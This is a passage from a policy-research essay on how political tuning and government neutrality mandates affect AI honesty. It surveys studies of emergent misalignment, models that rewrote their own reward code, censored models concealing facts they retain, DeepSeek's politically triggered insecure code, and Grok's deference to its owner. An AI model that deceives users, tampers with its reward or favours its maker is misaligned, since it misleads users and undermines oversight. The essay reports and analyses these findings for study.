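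The best-known result of this kind involves computer code, not politics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Graham and colleagues put insecure code into a prompt rather than fine-tuning on it, the effect didn't appear. The prompted model averaged 94.2 on eight standard questions and the fine-tuned one averaged 87.8, with lower scores meaning more misalignment.

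Terry summarizes a common hypothesis about the cause, which is that the model detects malicious intent in the insecure code and generalizes from it. If so, the effect of training on a political falsehood probably depends on whether the model still represents the truth. If it does and learns to hide it, the training resembles practice in deception. If it absorbs the official claim as a fact, it becomes inaccurate but not dishonest, and has less to generalize from. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) predicts that training models to deny having preferences will make their other self-reports less faithful, but it argues by analogy with emergent misalignment and doesn't test the prediction.

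Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect medical advice, mathematics and code, then gave it parts of MASK, Ren and colleagues' test of honesty under pressure. On questions about facts, the model scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after incorrect advice. For mathematics, the scores were 56.9 and 34.3. One comparison went the other way. Training on incorrect mathematics didn't reduce honesty when the task was to write disinformation.

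They also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. The model was deceptive in 22.16% of cases after training on correct medical advice and 34.46% after training on badly wrong advice, compared with 26.94% before either. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, where chance alone would not normally produce a 12-point gap.

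Hu and colleagues claim that a very small share of bad data is enough to make a model less honest. They mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions and responses. With 1% wrong answers, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On DeceptionBench, Llama's deception rate showed no clear rise until wrong answers made up 30% of the mixture, and at 50% it was back to the untrained model's level. Some models may therefore be quite sensitive to a few falsehoods, but 1% isn't a general threshold.

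*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 1–5% contamination triggers dishonesty in unrelated areas. The two teams share several members, so this result adds little independent support.

Some apparent harm comes from fine-tuning itself. Hu and colleagues' control, which used only ordinary instructions and no wrong answers, raised Llama's sycophancy rate from 13.96% to 27.91%, though this appears to be a change of only six answers out of 43.

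In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the most intensive version, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The same amount of text from Reddit lowered the score to 21.4%, and in the lightest version Reddit lowered it slightly more than Moltbook did. Without the Reddit comparison, an experimenter could easily have blamed the drop on the strange habits of AI agents. Brach and colleagues conclude that studies of emergent misalignment need such baselines.

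If a model becomes less truthful after training on government-approved answers, the cause could be the political content, the falsehoods, the style or simply further training on lower-quality text. Graham's team partly addresses this problem, because its right- and left-leaning training sets share the same questions and style but move the model in opposite directions, which general degradation from fine-tuning can't explain.

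Bad traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. Training another model on those numbers could make it misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A developer that generates training data with a politically tuned model therefore can't rely on filtering out political content to keep out the side effects.

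### Training on approval

The experiments above mostly gave models answers to copy. Deference to government could also arise from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The developer then chooses only what to reward, not what the model learns.

In the classic demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring. The earliest task rewarded agreement with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In a small share of trials, models that had been through the whole series then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which no task had taught them to do. This shows that political flattery can be an early step towards more serious cheating, but it does not show that flattery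 alone leads to such cheating.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Graham and colleagues cite this as evidence that emergent misalignment also occurs under reinforcement learning. Their own experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether ideology spreads the same way when a model is rewarded for it.

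An experiment by Hu and colleagues more closely resembled the pressure a biased judge would put on a model. They had Llama 3.1 8B act as a therapist in conversations with simulated users, some of whom held biased or harmful views about their own situation. In one scenario, a recovering alcoholic comes home from the office tempted to drink heavily. The simulated users rated their satisfaction with the replies, and the researchers trained the model on its best-rated conversations.

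The trained model's rate on DeceptionBench was 27.93% with no biased users, 30.51% with 10% biased users, 28.84% with 20%, 33.52% with 50%, and 36.52% with only biased users. Hu and colleagues emphasize the result for 10%, but on a test of about 180 questions, the increase over no biased users amounts to four or five answers and could easily be chance. Even the increase with only biased users is less than twice the standard error by a rough calculation. The general upward trend is more persuasive than any single comparison.

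A biased share of 5% lowered the honesty test score from 47.81 to 44.89. The score fell further, from 48.00 to 41.4, with a training method that also used the worst-rated conversations as examples to avoid. Results on the sycophancy part of DeceptionBench rose steadily from 23% to 37% under the simpler method but showed no trend under the other method.

There is thus moderate evidence that training a model on the approval of people with bad judgment makes it less honest elsewhere. But the users in this experiment wanted comfort about drinking or illness, and a government reviewer would want something different. A reviewer who rewarded accurate answers and appropriate doubt would be training the model to be more honest.

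### The missing experiment

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, trained a model to satisfy a government. The nearest evidence comes from deployed models whose makers tuned them politically, but outsiders can't see what else changed in them. A controlled experiment could resolve much of this uncertainty, and most of its components already exist.

It would start with one open-weight model and train separate copies on the same few hundred political questions. The copies would differ only in what the training rewards:

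- accurate answers in a plain tone, as a control;
- accurate answers that lead with facts favorable to the government;
- false answers that favor the government;
- whatever a simulated official rates highly, through reinforcement learning;
- accuracy and calibration, also through reinforcement learning, which is what the truth-seeking principle asks for.

Another copy would receive only a system prompt with a neutrality instruction. The researchers would run every version twice, once with a Republican government and once with a Democratic one, to distinguish deference to whoever governs from a shift to the right or left. They would also repeat each training run several times and vary the political share of the data from 100% down to 1% or less, since a real developer's share would be near the bottom of that range.

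The tests would cover subjects outside the training questions and include a swap test that names the governing party, honesty under pressure, pushback against delusions, and Brier scores on settled claims that embarrass each party. The sample must be much larger than in past work. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference d between two rates near p takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² questions for each model. The researchers would need roughly 5,000 questions instead of 180 to confirm a rise like the one Hu and colleagues found with 10% biased users, from about 28% to 30.5%.

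Researchers would also have to find out whether a model that repeats the official falsehood still represents the truth. Neutral questions may not reveal this if the training was thorough. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes one possible method, fine-tuning the model on examples of honest answers, including admissions that an earlier answer was dishonest. If the model then states the suppressed fact, even though the examples never mentioned it, it had retained that fact.

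If the copies trained on falsehoods were the only ones to become less honest, a mandate would be fairly safe as long as officials never demanded a false statement. If the copies trained on an official's approval also began to flatter ordinary users, the danger would come from the review process, even if the individual answers were accurate. If the copy trained for accuracy improved on every test while the control stayed the same, that would be the best evidence yet for enforcing only the truth-seeking principle.

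Academic researchers could run all of these experiments on open models for a modest sum, but the results might not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose training is longer and more varied. Only the developers of those models can test them. Whenever they retrain a model for political balance, they could measure honesty and pushback before and after the change and publish the scores in the model cards that agencies already request.

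## Models already tuned to a government's or an owner's preferences

Nobody has run that controlled experiment, but companies have already released models tuned to suit a government or an owner. Researchers can treat these models as poorly controlled natural experiments by comparing their answers with those of other models. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese models and from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI.

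### China's content rules

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarizes China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Providers of 238 services completed the registration in 2024.

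The regulator also expects companies to test for compliance. According to Ball and Hackemann, who rely on a 2024 press report, each company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that its model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

### Refusals, omissions and false statements

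Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8%.

On a separate measure, an answer was counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct one. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan refused most often but gave completely inaccurate answers only 8% of the time. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, so the model that refuses most isn't necessarily the most misleading.

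The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, like an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. The rest were fabrications, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist, though a weak model could make that mistake without political tuning.

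Censored training data could explain part of the pattern, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese web. But the Chinese models also refused far more often than the others when Pan and Xu asked in English. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version from before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came out of academic research, which may be the real reason it refused less. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the censorship.

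Language mattered more in a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. Answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but academic audits have produced similar results.

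Recent models show the pattern too. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims. When a claim was factually grounded but critical of China, most of the Chinese models complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than they did for matched harmless claims, so a general reluctance to write about politics can't be the cause. The exception was GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, which suggests that Chinese developers don't all tune their models equally strictly.

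DeepSeek appears to censor at several points. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 with 646 sensitive prompts. The company's servers sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which looks like the work of an output filter. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's site with a copy that Amazon hosts. Only the version on DeepSeek's site deviated from other companies' models on China-related topics.

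Other evidence shows that some of the censorship is in the weights. When the security company CrowdStrike ran R1 without any outside filter, the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Its reasoning sometimes contained a full plan for the code, followed by a one-line refusal. Arbabi and Kerschbaum averaged how unusual a model's answers were across 100 questions, so their test could miss strong censorship of a few subjects.

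Some of R1's censorship may come from late in its training. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, gave stock pro-China answers to 12.92% of 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1, and refused 0.48%. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two models because the researchers chose the prompts for their effect on R1.

### Whether the models know better

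Some Chinese models make false statements about China even though they have stored the correct information, which makes them dishonest and not just inaccurate. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

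Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller model produced 26% of the facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, it produced 73%, so it still contained many of the facts it had left out. The Qwen3 models could also recognize their own false answers. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, the models classified them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

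The rates aren't typical, because Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately. The censorship may be shallow. None of the methods removed every falsehood, but fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions and answers made the models more truthful too, so a customer could partly undo the censorship by accident.

### DeepSeek's insecure code

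If a model learns to be dishonest about politics, it might become dishonest in other work too. In a public health example from *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek defended the suppression of parents who protested after lead poisoning in Shaanxi, though that question was itself political. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a more surprising side effect, linking political triggers to security flaws in the code DeepSeek writes.

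CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks. It varied the system prompt in 121 ways, for example by changing who the code was for or where they were based, and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses. Another model graded the code and identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also graded.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". There were only 250 responses to each version of the prompt, so one gap of this size among so many comparisons could be chance. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. That is better evidence, but CrowdStrike gives a vulnerability rate only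 for the Tibet trigger.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suspects emergent misalignment, in which training R1 to support the party may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs" that then made its code worse. CrowdStrike sells security products and so has a commercial interest in security flaws, though it published its study design in some detail.

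A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, casts doubt on the conjecture that political training caused the bad code. If the conjecture were right, a model less censored than R1 should be affected less. Casademunt and colleagues left this model out of their study because it stated far fewer falsehoods about China than R1 did, yet CrowdStrike found that political triggers often affected its code even more than R1's.

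An attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's finding failed, but it was too small to be conclusive. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes work from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The team tried two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. It also found none on 282 samples from a standard security test, graded by software that checks code for known flaws.

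The team would have needed about 420 responses per condition to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%, by the rule of thumb for comparing two rates. In one of its experiments, R1 wrote vulnerable code 85% of the time even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. No other replication seems to exist, so the effect is still unconfirmed.

### Grok and its owner

Grok is an example of a model whose owner, rather than a government, objected to its answers. According to Ball and Hackemann, Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, including some about left-wing violence. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged that a change to Grok's system prompt had blocked sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ball and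 Hackemann treat this as deliberate, while xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt.

In July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction and apologized.

xAI's explanation was that a software update had given the bot old instructions for about 16 hours. They told it to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, so it imitated extremist users. If so, the failure was partly sycophancy and not just ideology. Users were also trying to provoke the bot, and outsiders can't check xAI's account. But the posts stopped after xAI changed the instructions, which suggests that the prompt was an important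 cause.

The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. xAI said that when the model was asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it had none and looked for the views of its company or owner. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis. By xAI's account, Grok inferred whose views mattered from knowing who had made it, without anyone telling it to defer to Musk.

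Musk has limited control over Grok's politics, however. In Schaul's 2026 test, Grok 4.3 still often gave only left-leaning arguments. It favors xAI more consistently.

### Loyalty to the company

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their creators' controversies. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was accurate or whether to cancel a subscription. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favorable it was to the company in the story.

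A simple average would mislead, because some models are kinder to everyone and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore broke each score into parts:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + request + θχ + random error.

Here χ is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ otherwise, so θ measures how much more favorably a model treats its maker than other companies. θ is scaled so that 1 would mean complete favor toward the maker and complete disfavor toward every other company.

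| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are statistically significant. xAI's result corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14, which is too little for a user to notice in one conversation. When asked in one request what a user should do about the report that Grok consulted Musk's posts, Grok 4.3 recommended no changes and praised xAI's "transparency and speed of response".

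A keyword search for doubts that a story was genuine flagged 22% of Claude models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Two Claude models sometimes disclosed their conflict of interest, which no other tested model did.

The cause is unknown. A company could have deliberately trained its model to protect its reputation, or the tendency could have arisen unintentionally, for instance because the training data included employees' writing. The newest models from the four companies whose models showed partiality were the least partial, or tied for the least. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

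A model can defer to a government without favoring the company that built it. Alibaba's Qwen models are censored on Chinese politics but showed no measurable favoritism towards Alibaba. Testing for one bias therefore can't replace testing for the other.

### What carries over to American procurement

China's results don't predict the American mandate's effects. China's rules cover services for the general public, forbid particular political content and require approval before release. An American company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same model to everyone else. American developers also don't have to train on a web that the state has censored for decades.

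But under both the Chinese and the American rules, the government states a vague goal and the company works out how to meet it. Chinese companies at least know that regulators expect large sets of political test questions. If an American vendor responded to the uncertainty by making its model vaguer about sensitive facts, the model might still contain the facts it leaves out, as the Qwen models do.

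Grok's failures occurred without a censorship law, so they are more relevant to an American vendor. The July 2025 episode followed hurried changes to the system prompt that were meant to correct a perceived political bias. A vendor facing the Pentagon's short deadline for answering complaints would probably change its system prompt too. It could reduce the risk by testing the new prompt on unrelated subjects and against hostile users before releasing it.

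Grok's searches for Musk's views also suggest that a model might defer to a customer without being instructed to. A government variant usually has a system prompt that names the agency it serves. If that leads the model to protect the agency's reputation, reviewers could read all of its instructions without finding the problem.

Finke and Casper's method could detect this. Testers would replace the companies with successive administrations and the news stories with controversies about each, then compare the government variant with the public version of the same model. They would need many prompt pairs, since a handful would not reveal an effect the size of OpenAI's. Outsiders could run similar tests on Qwen and DeepSeek because anyone can download those models, but they would need the vendor's or the agency's permission to test the government variants of most leading American models.

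## Scientific questions on which officials and the evidence disagree

A model that defers to an agency does the most damage where the agency is wrong. The Unbiased AI Principles require models to prioritize "scientific inquiry" and to acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". But neither the executive order nor Vought's memorandum defines "reliable" or specifies who decides what qualifies.

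Suppose an agency publishes a statement that conflicts with most of the research on a subject. If the statement counts as reliable information, then the reliable information on that subject is now contradictory, and a compliant model must express doubt. If only the research counts, the model should answer as it did before.

The wording slightly favors the second reading, because scientific inquiry is a method and neither document requires a model to follow an agency's conclusions. However, the agency that buys a model also judges whether it complies, so the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would be judging an answer that contradicts a disputed statement it published.

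### Vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The earlier page said that research showed no link and cited a 2013 CDC study, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). The new page calls that conclusion "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that researchers have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years before taking office.

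FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) examines the CDC's reasons. The agency noted that autism diagnoses rose as infants received more vaccines, but conceded that correlation doesn't prove causation. It cited a 2014 study that compared the trend in autism with the trend in the amount of aluminum that manufacturers add to vaccines to strengthen the immune response. It said no studies show that seven vaccines given in the first year of life don't cause autism. It also discounted the research on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine because none of the studies was a randomized trial.

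Some of this is accurate. Researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately, and randomized trials give stronger evidence about causes. But doctors can't ethically withhold a vaccine they know works, so researchers have to compare children whose families made different choices. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics says more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, clearly show no link between vaccines and autism. The 2014 study compared only overall trends, the weakest kind of evidence. A Danish study published in July 2025 used individual records of more than 1.2 million children and found no association between the aluminum in vaccines and autism.

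The CDC also used the Danish study, but picked two of its 15 supplementary figures and tables. One showed, based on few cases, a higher risk of a single autism-related diagnosis during part of the study period. The study's secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 (540 × 0.05) would look significant by chance even if aluminum had no effect.

The CDC's claim that studies "have not ruled out" a link is true only in a sense that applies to every harmless thing. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a large one can show that it must be small. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 600,000 children and find autism in 1% of each, or 6,000 cases per group. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates is about

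√(1/6,000 + 1/6,000) ≈ 0.018.

The margin of error is about twice that, so the study would rule out an increase in risk of more than about 4%. These numbers are invented, and they account only for chance. Families who refuse vaccines may also differ from others in ways that affect diagnosis, so it matters that researchers got the same result in several countries.

Given the evidence, a model should say firmly that vaccines do not cause autism. It can still describe both positions on whether schools should require vaccination, because that question also depends on how much weight people give to parental choice and to the protection of other children.

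### How the official position changed

The CDC left the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" in place but added an asterisk. According to the footnote, quoted in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician, had obtained the promise before voting to confirm Kennedy. The page contradicted itself, so a model that treated it as authoritative could have quoted it for either answer.

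HHS edited the page again in July 2026, when it needed Cassidy's support for a nominee to lead the CDC. The new sentence, quoted in Owermohle's *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (2026), said that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism. That is true, but it isn't a reason to suspect vaccines. Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026) reports that the page still said studies had not ruled out a link. A week after the edit, Cassidy called any assertion of a link wrong and said that talks about the website would continue, according to Owermohle's *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote* (2026).

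On 10 August Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines. The order doesn't directly mention autism, but he publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in cases. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research program had produced no evidence of a link by then. The White House didn't tell them what research Trump was relying on.

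Eight days earlier, Kennedy had told parents to vaccinate their children against measles. In a survey that month of 1,904 adults, 31% said he recommends the measles vaccine, 29% said he doesn't, and 40% were unsure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026). A developer that wanted its model to defer to the government would first have to determine the government's position.

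In the same survey, 55% of people said the pediatricians' statement was closer to their own view, 18% said the CDC's was, and 27% were unsure. These results don't show which statement is true, but it is hard to call a firm answer partisan when so few people prefer the alternative.

AP's *Kennedy tells anti-vaccine activists they have a friend in Trump's White House* (2026) describes the worst U.S. year for measles since 1991 and seven reported deaths associated with the disease in two years. A parent who delays the MMR vaccine because a chatbot said it was an open question whether the vaccine causes autism would leave a child exposed during an outbreak.

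### How much an official statement adds to the evidence

An official statement can be evidence, but its weight depends on whether the agency would have said something else if the facts were different. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the odds that a claim is true are O before the agency speaks, then afterwards they should be

O × P(statement if the claim is true) / P(statement if the claim is false).

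Suppose, using invented figures, that other evidence gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. A careful agency might endorse the claim 50% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. An endorsement would then be 50 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, and would raise the claim's chance of being true from 1% to about 34%. Now suppose the agency's head believed the claim before taking office, and the agency would therefore endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. An endorsement would then be only 1.125 times as likely if the claim were true, and would raise the chance from 1% to about 1.1%.

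The CDC's page is much closer to the second case. Kennedy held his views before he ran HHS, and the page cited no new study that found a link. CDC career staff had no part in the change, according to press reports cited by FactCheck.org. HHS defended the page as part of an effort to reflect "ongoing scientific inquiry", nearly the executive order's phrase. An agency can always claim to be engaged in scientific inquiry, so the term protects accuracy only if someone checks the research behind the claim.

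Agencies sometimes know things the public doesn't. A drug regulator may see a company's unpublished trial results, for example, and its warning could justify doubt before anyone else can check it. That is a good reason to take agencies seriously in general, but it gives little reason to defer to HHS here, because HHS hasn't shown that it has such data. A psychologist who leads a coalition of autism scientists told Seitz and Armour that Kennedy's autism research was "about the most closed project" she had ever heard of. Secret research might be sound, but a model can't give it much weight until someone publishes it.

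An agency statement that disagrees with the research makes reliable information contradictory only if it adds new data or comes from a process that would probably have reached the opposite conclusion if the facts had been different.

### The chatbot on the government's nutrition site

In early 2026 the government directed the public to a chatbot that sometimes disagreed with official advice. Kennedy and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, released new dietary guidelines in January, and an HHS press release, *WTAS* (2026), presented them as a historic reset. Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) reports that the accompanying website, Realfood.gov, sent people with nutrition questions to Grok. The head of the Food and Drug Administration's food program promised parents "clear and concise answers".

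Some of the answers contradicted the guidelines. *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* (Mullin, 2026) reports that the site disagreed with Kennedy's claim that Americans need more protein. A second test, STAT's *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*, found that the site's chatbot gave the new food pyramid a mixed review. EMARKETER's *New gov’t nutrition hub promotes Grok as tool for food advice* reports that Grok, when asked whether credible science supported the pyramid, raised concerns about its emphasis on saturated fat and animal protein.

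This is mild evidence against the fear that a model will defer to any government that uses it, and it is more striking because Grok had been searching for its owner's opinions only months before. But the journalists asked only a few questions and didn't compare Grok's answers on the site with its answers elsewhere. Visitors had to sign up to Grok after a few questions, which suggests that they were using the ordinary public version rather than a government one.

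It is also unclear whether the neutrality mandate applied. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports the White House and the two departments didn't answer when asked whether Grok was used under a government contract, or what safeguards kept its answers accurate. The "best food options" in the title are foods Grok suggested inserting into the rectum, so Grok may have been able to disagree with officials more because no one was supervising it than because anyone decided to let it.

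The right answer about diet is harder to state than the one about autism, because nutrition researchers often depend on people's reports of what they ate and can rarely control anyone's diet for years. A model that followed the guidelines would simply recommend more protein, while an answer based on the evidence would cover who might benefit from more, how strong the research is, and where the guidelines go further than the research does. Cost, taste and concern for animals also affect what people should eat, and no study can settle how much those matter.

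No published test appears to systematically compare chatbots' answers with official positions that conflict with the evidence. The nutrition site would have been a convenient place to run one. A tester could have asked Grok the same questions through the site and directly, repeated each one many times, and had dietitians grade the answers without knowing which came through the site.

### Climate change

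Officials can also discourage discussion of a subject without denying any facts about it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology remove references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) contrasts this recommendation with the executive order's call for scientific inquiry.

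Deleting a reference to climate change doesn't contradict the evidence that greenhouse gases from human activity warm the planet, even if every official statement counts as reliable information. A model should therefore state the cause of recent warming firmly and hedge only on questions that are uncertain, such as how much a given region's rainfall will change. But a cautious vendor might read the deletion as a hint and make its model vaguer about the whole subject.

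A government's decision not to regulate emissions is a policy choice that depends partly on values. A model should report that decision accurately, but the decision isn't evidence about what the gases do.

### The definition of sex

The dispute about sex differs from the others because much of it is about what a word should mean. If a model stated the biology correctly and also explained what gender identity means, its answer could satisfy the White House order's demand for undistorted facts about sex but still conflict with the order's objection to "transgenderism".

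Biologists can answer empirical questions about sex, such as which bodies produce eggs or sperm, how chromosomes and hormones affect development, and how often a person's traits don't all fit one sex. A model should answer these questions the same way whoever governs. Deciding which of those traits a law should use to classify people also depends on the purpose of the classification, and people who agree on every biological fact can disagree about that purpose. A definition based on eggs and sperm may suit a biology textbook, but a prison or a sports league has to decide what its classification is for.

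A government can settle what "sex" means in its own regulations, because its definition has legal force there. A federal employee who asks how to complete a form needs the agency's definition, and a model that used another would be wrong. But if a student asks how biologists define sex, the model would be wrong to defer to the government, which has no special authority over biology.

The same distinction applies to vaccines. The CDC is the natural authority on what it recommends, but not the only one, because a judge halted some of the administration's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule. A model that repeated the agency's announcement without mentioning the court's ruling would have misinformed the user about which changes were in effect.

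### Four ways to answer

A developer could train a model to state the evidence, defer to the agency, present both sides, or decline to answer. The table applies each policy to the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

| Policy | Typical answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the evidence | Large studies have found no link. | The user doesn't learn that the CDC disagrees, or why. |
| Defer to the agency | Studies have not ruled out a link. | The answer changes when officials change their minds, even without new research. |
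| Present both sides | Pediatricians see no link, but the CDC considers the question open. | The user can't tell which side has better evidence. |
| Decline | Please ask your doctor. | The user learns nothing. |

A deferential model would have told parents on 18 November 2025 that there was no link and on 20 November that there might be one, although researchers had discovered nothing new in between. This could happen without political pressure on the developer. If a model searches the web and ranks government sites highly, its answer can change as soon as the agency edits a page. To avoid this, a developer needs to have the model check the sources an official page cites before repeating its conclusion.

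Presenting both sides of a question when the evidence strongly favors one side creates false balance and worsens the model's calibration. It looks safer to a vendor because each sentence is accurate and neither side can say that the model ignored it. Presenting both sides works much better for school vaccine requirements, where the disagreement is partly about values.

Declining to answer is the easiest policy to defend against a charge of bias, and a model that always declines will pass a swap test. Declining may be reasonable when the answer depends on a patient's medical history. But when a general question has a well-supported answer, declining withholds information that the model should provide under the truth-seeking principle. OpenAI also counts unjustified refusals of political questions as a fault in its bias test.

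Stating the evidence is the best of the four for factual questions, but a model should usually mention a conflicting official position as well. Users may have read the CDC page and will want to know why the model disagrees. If the model leaves the page out, they may reasonably suspect that it is hiding something. An answer to the vaccine question could read:

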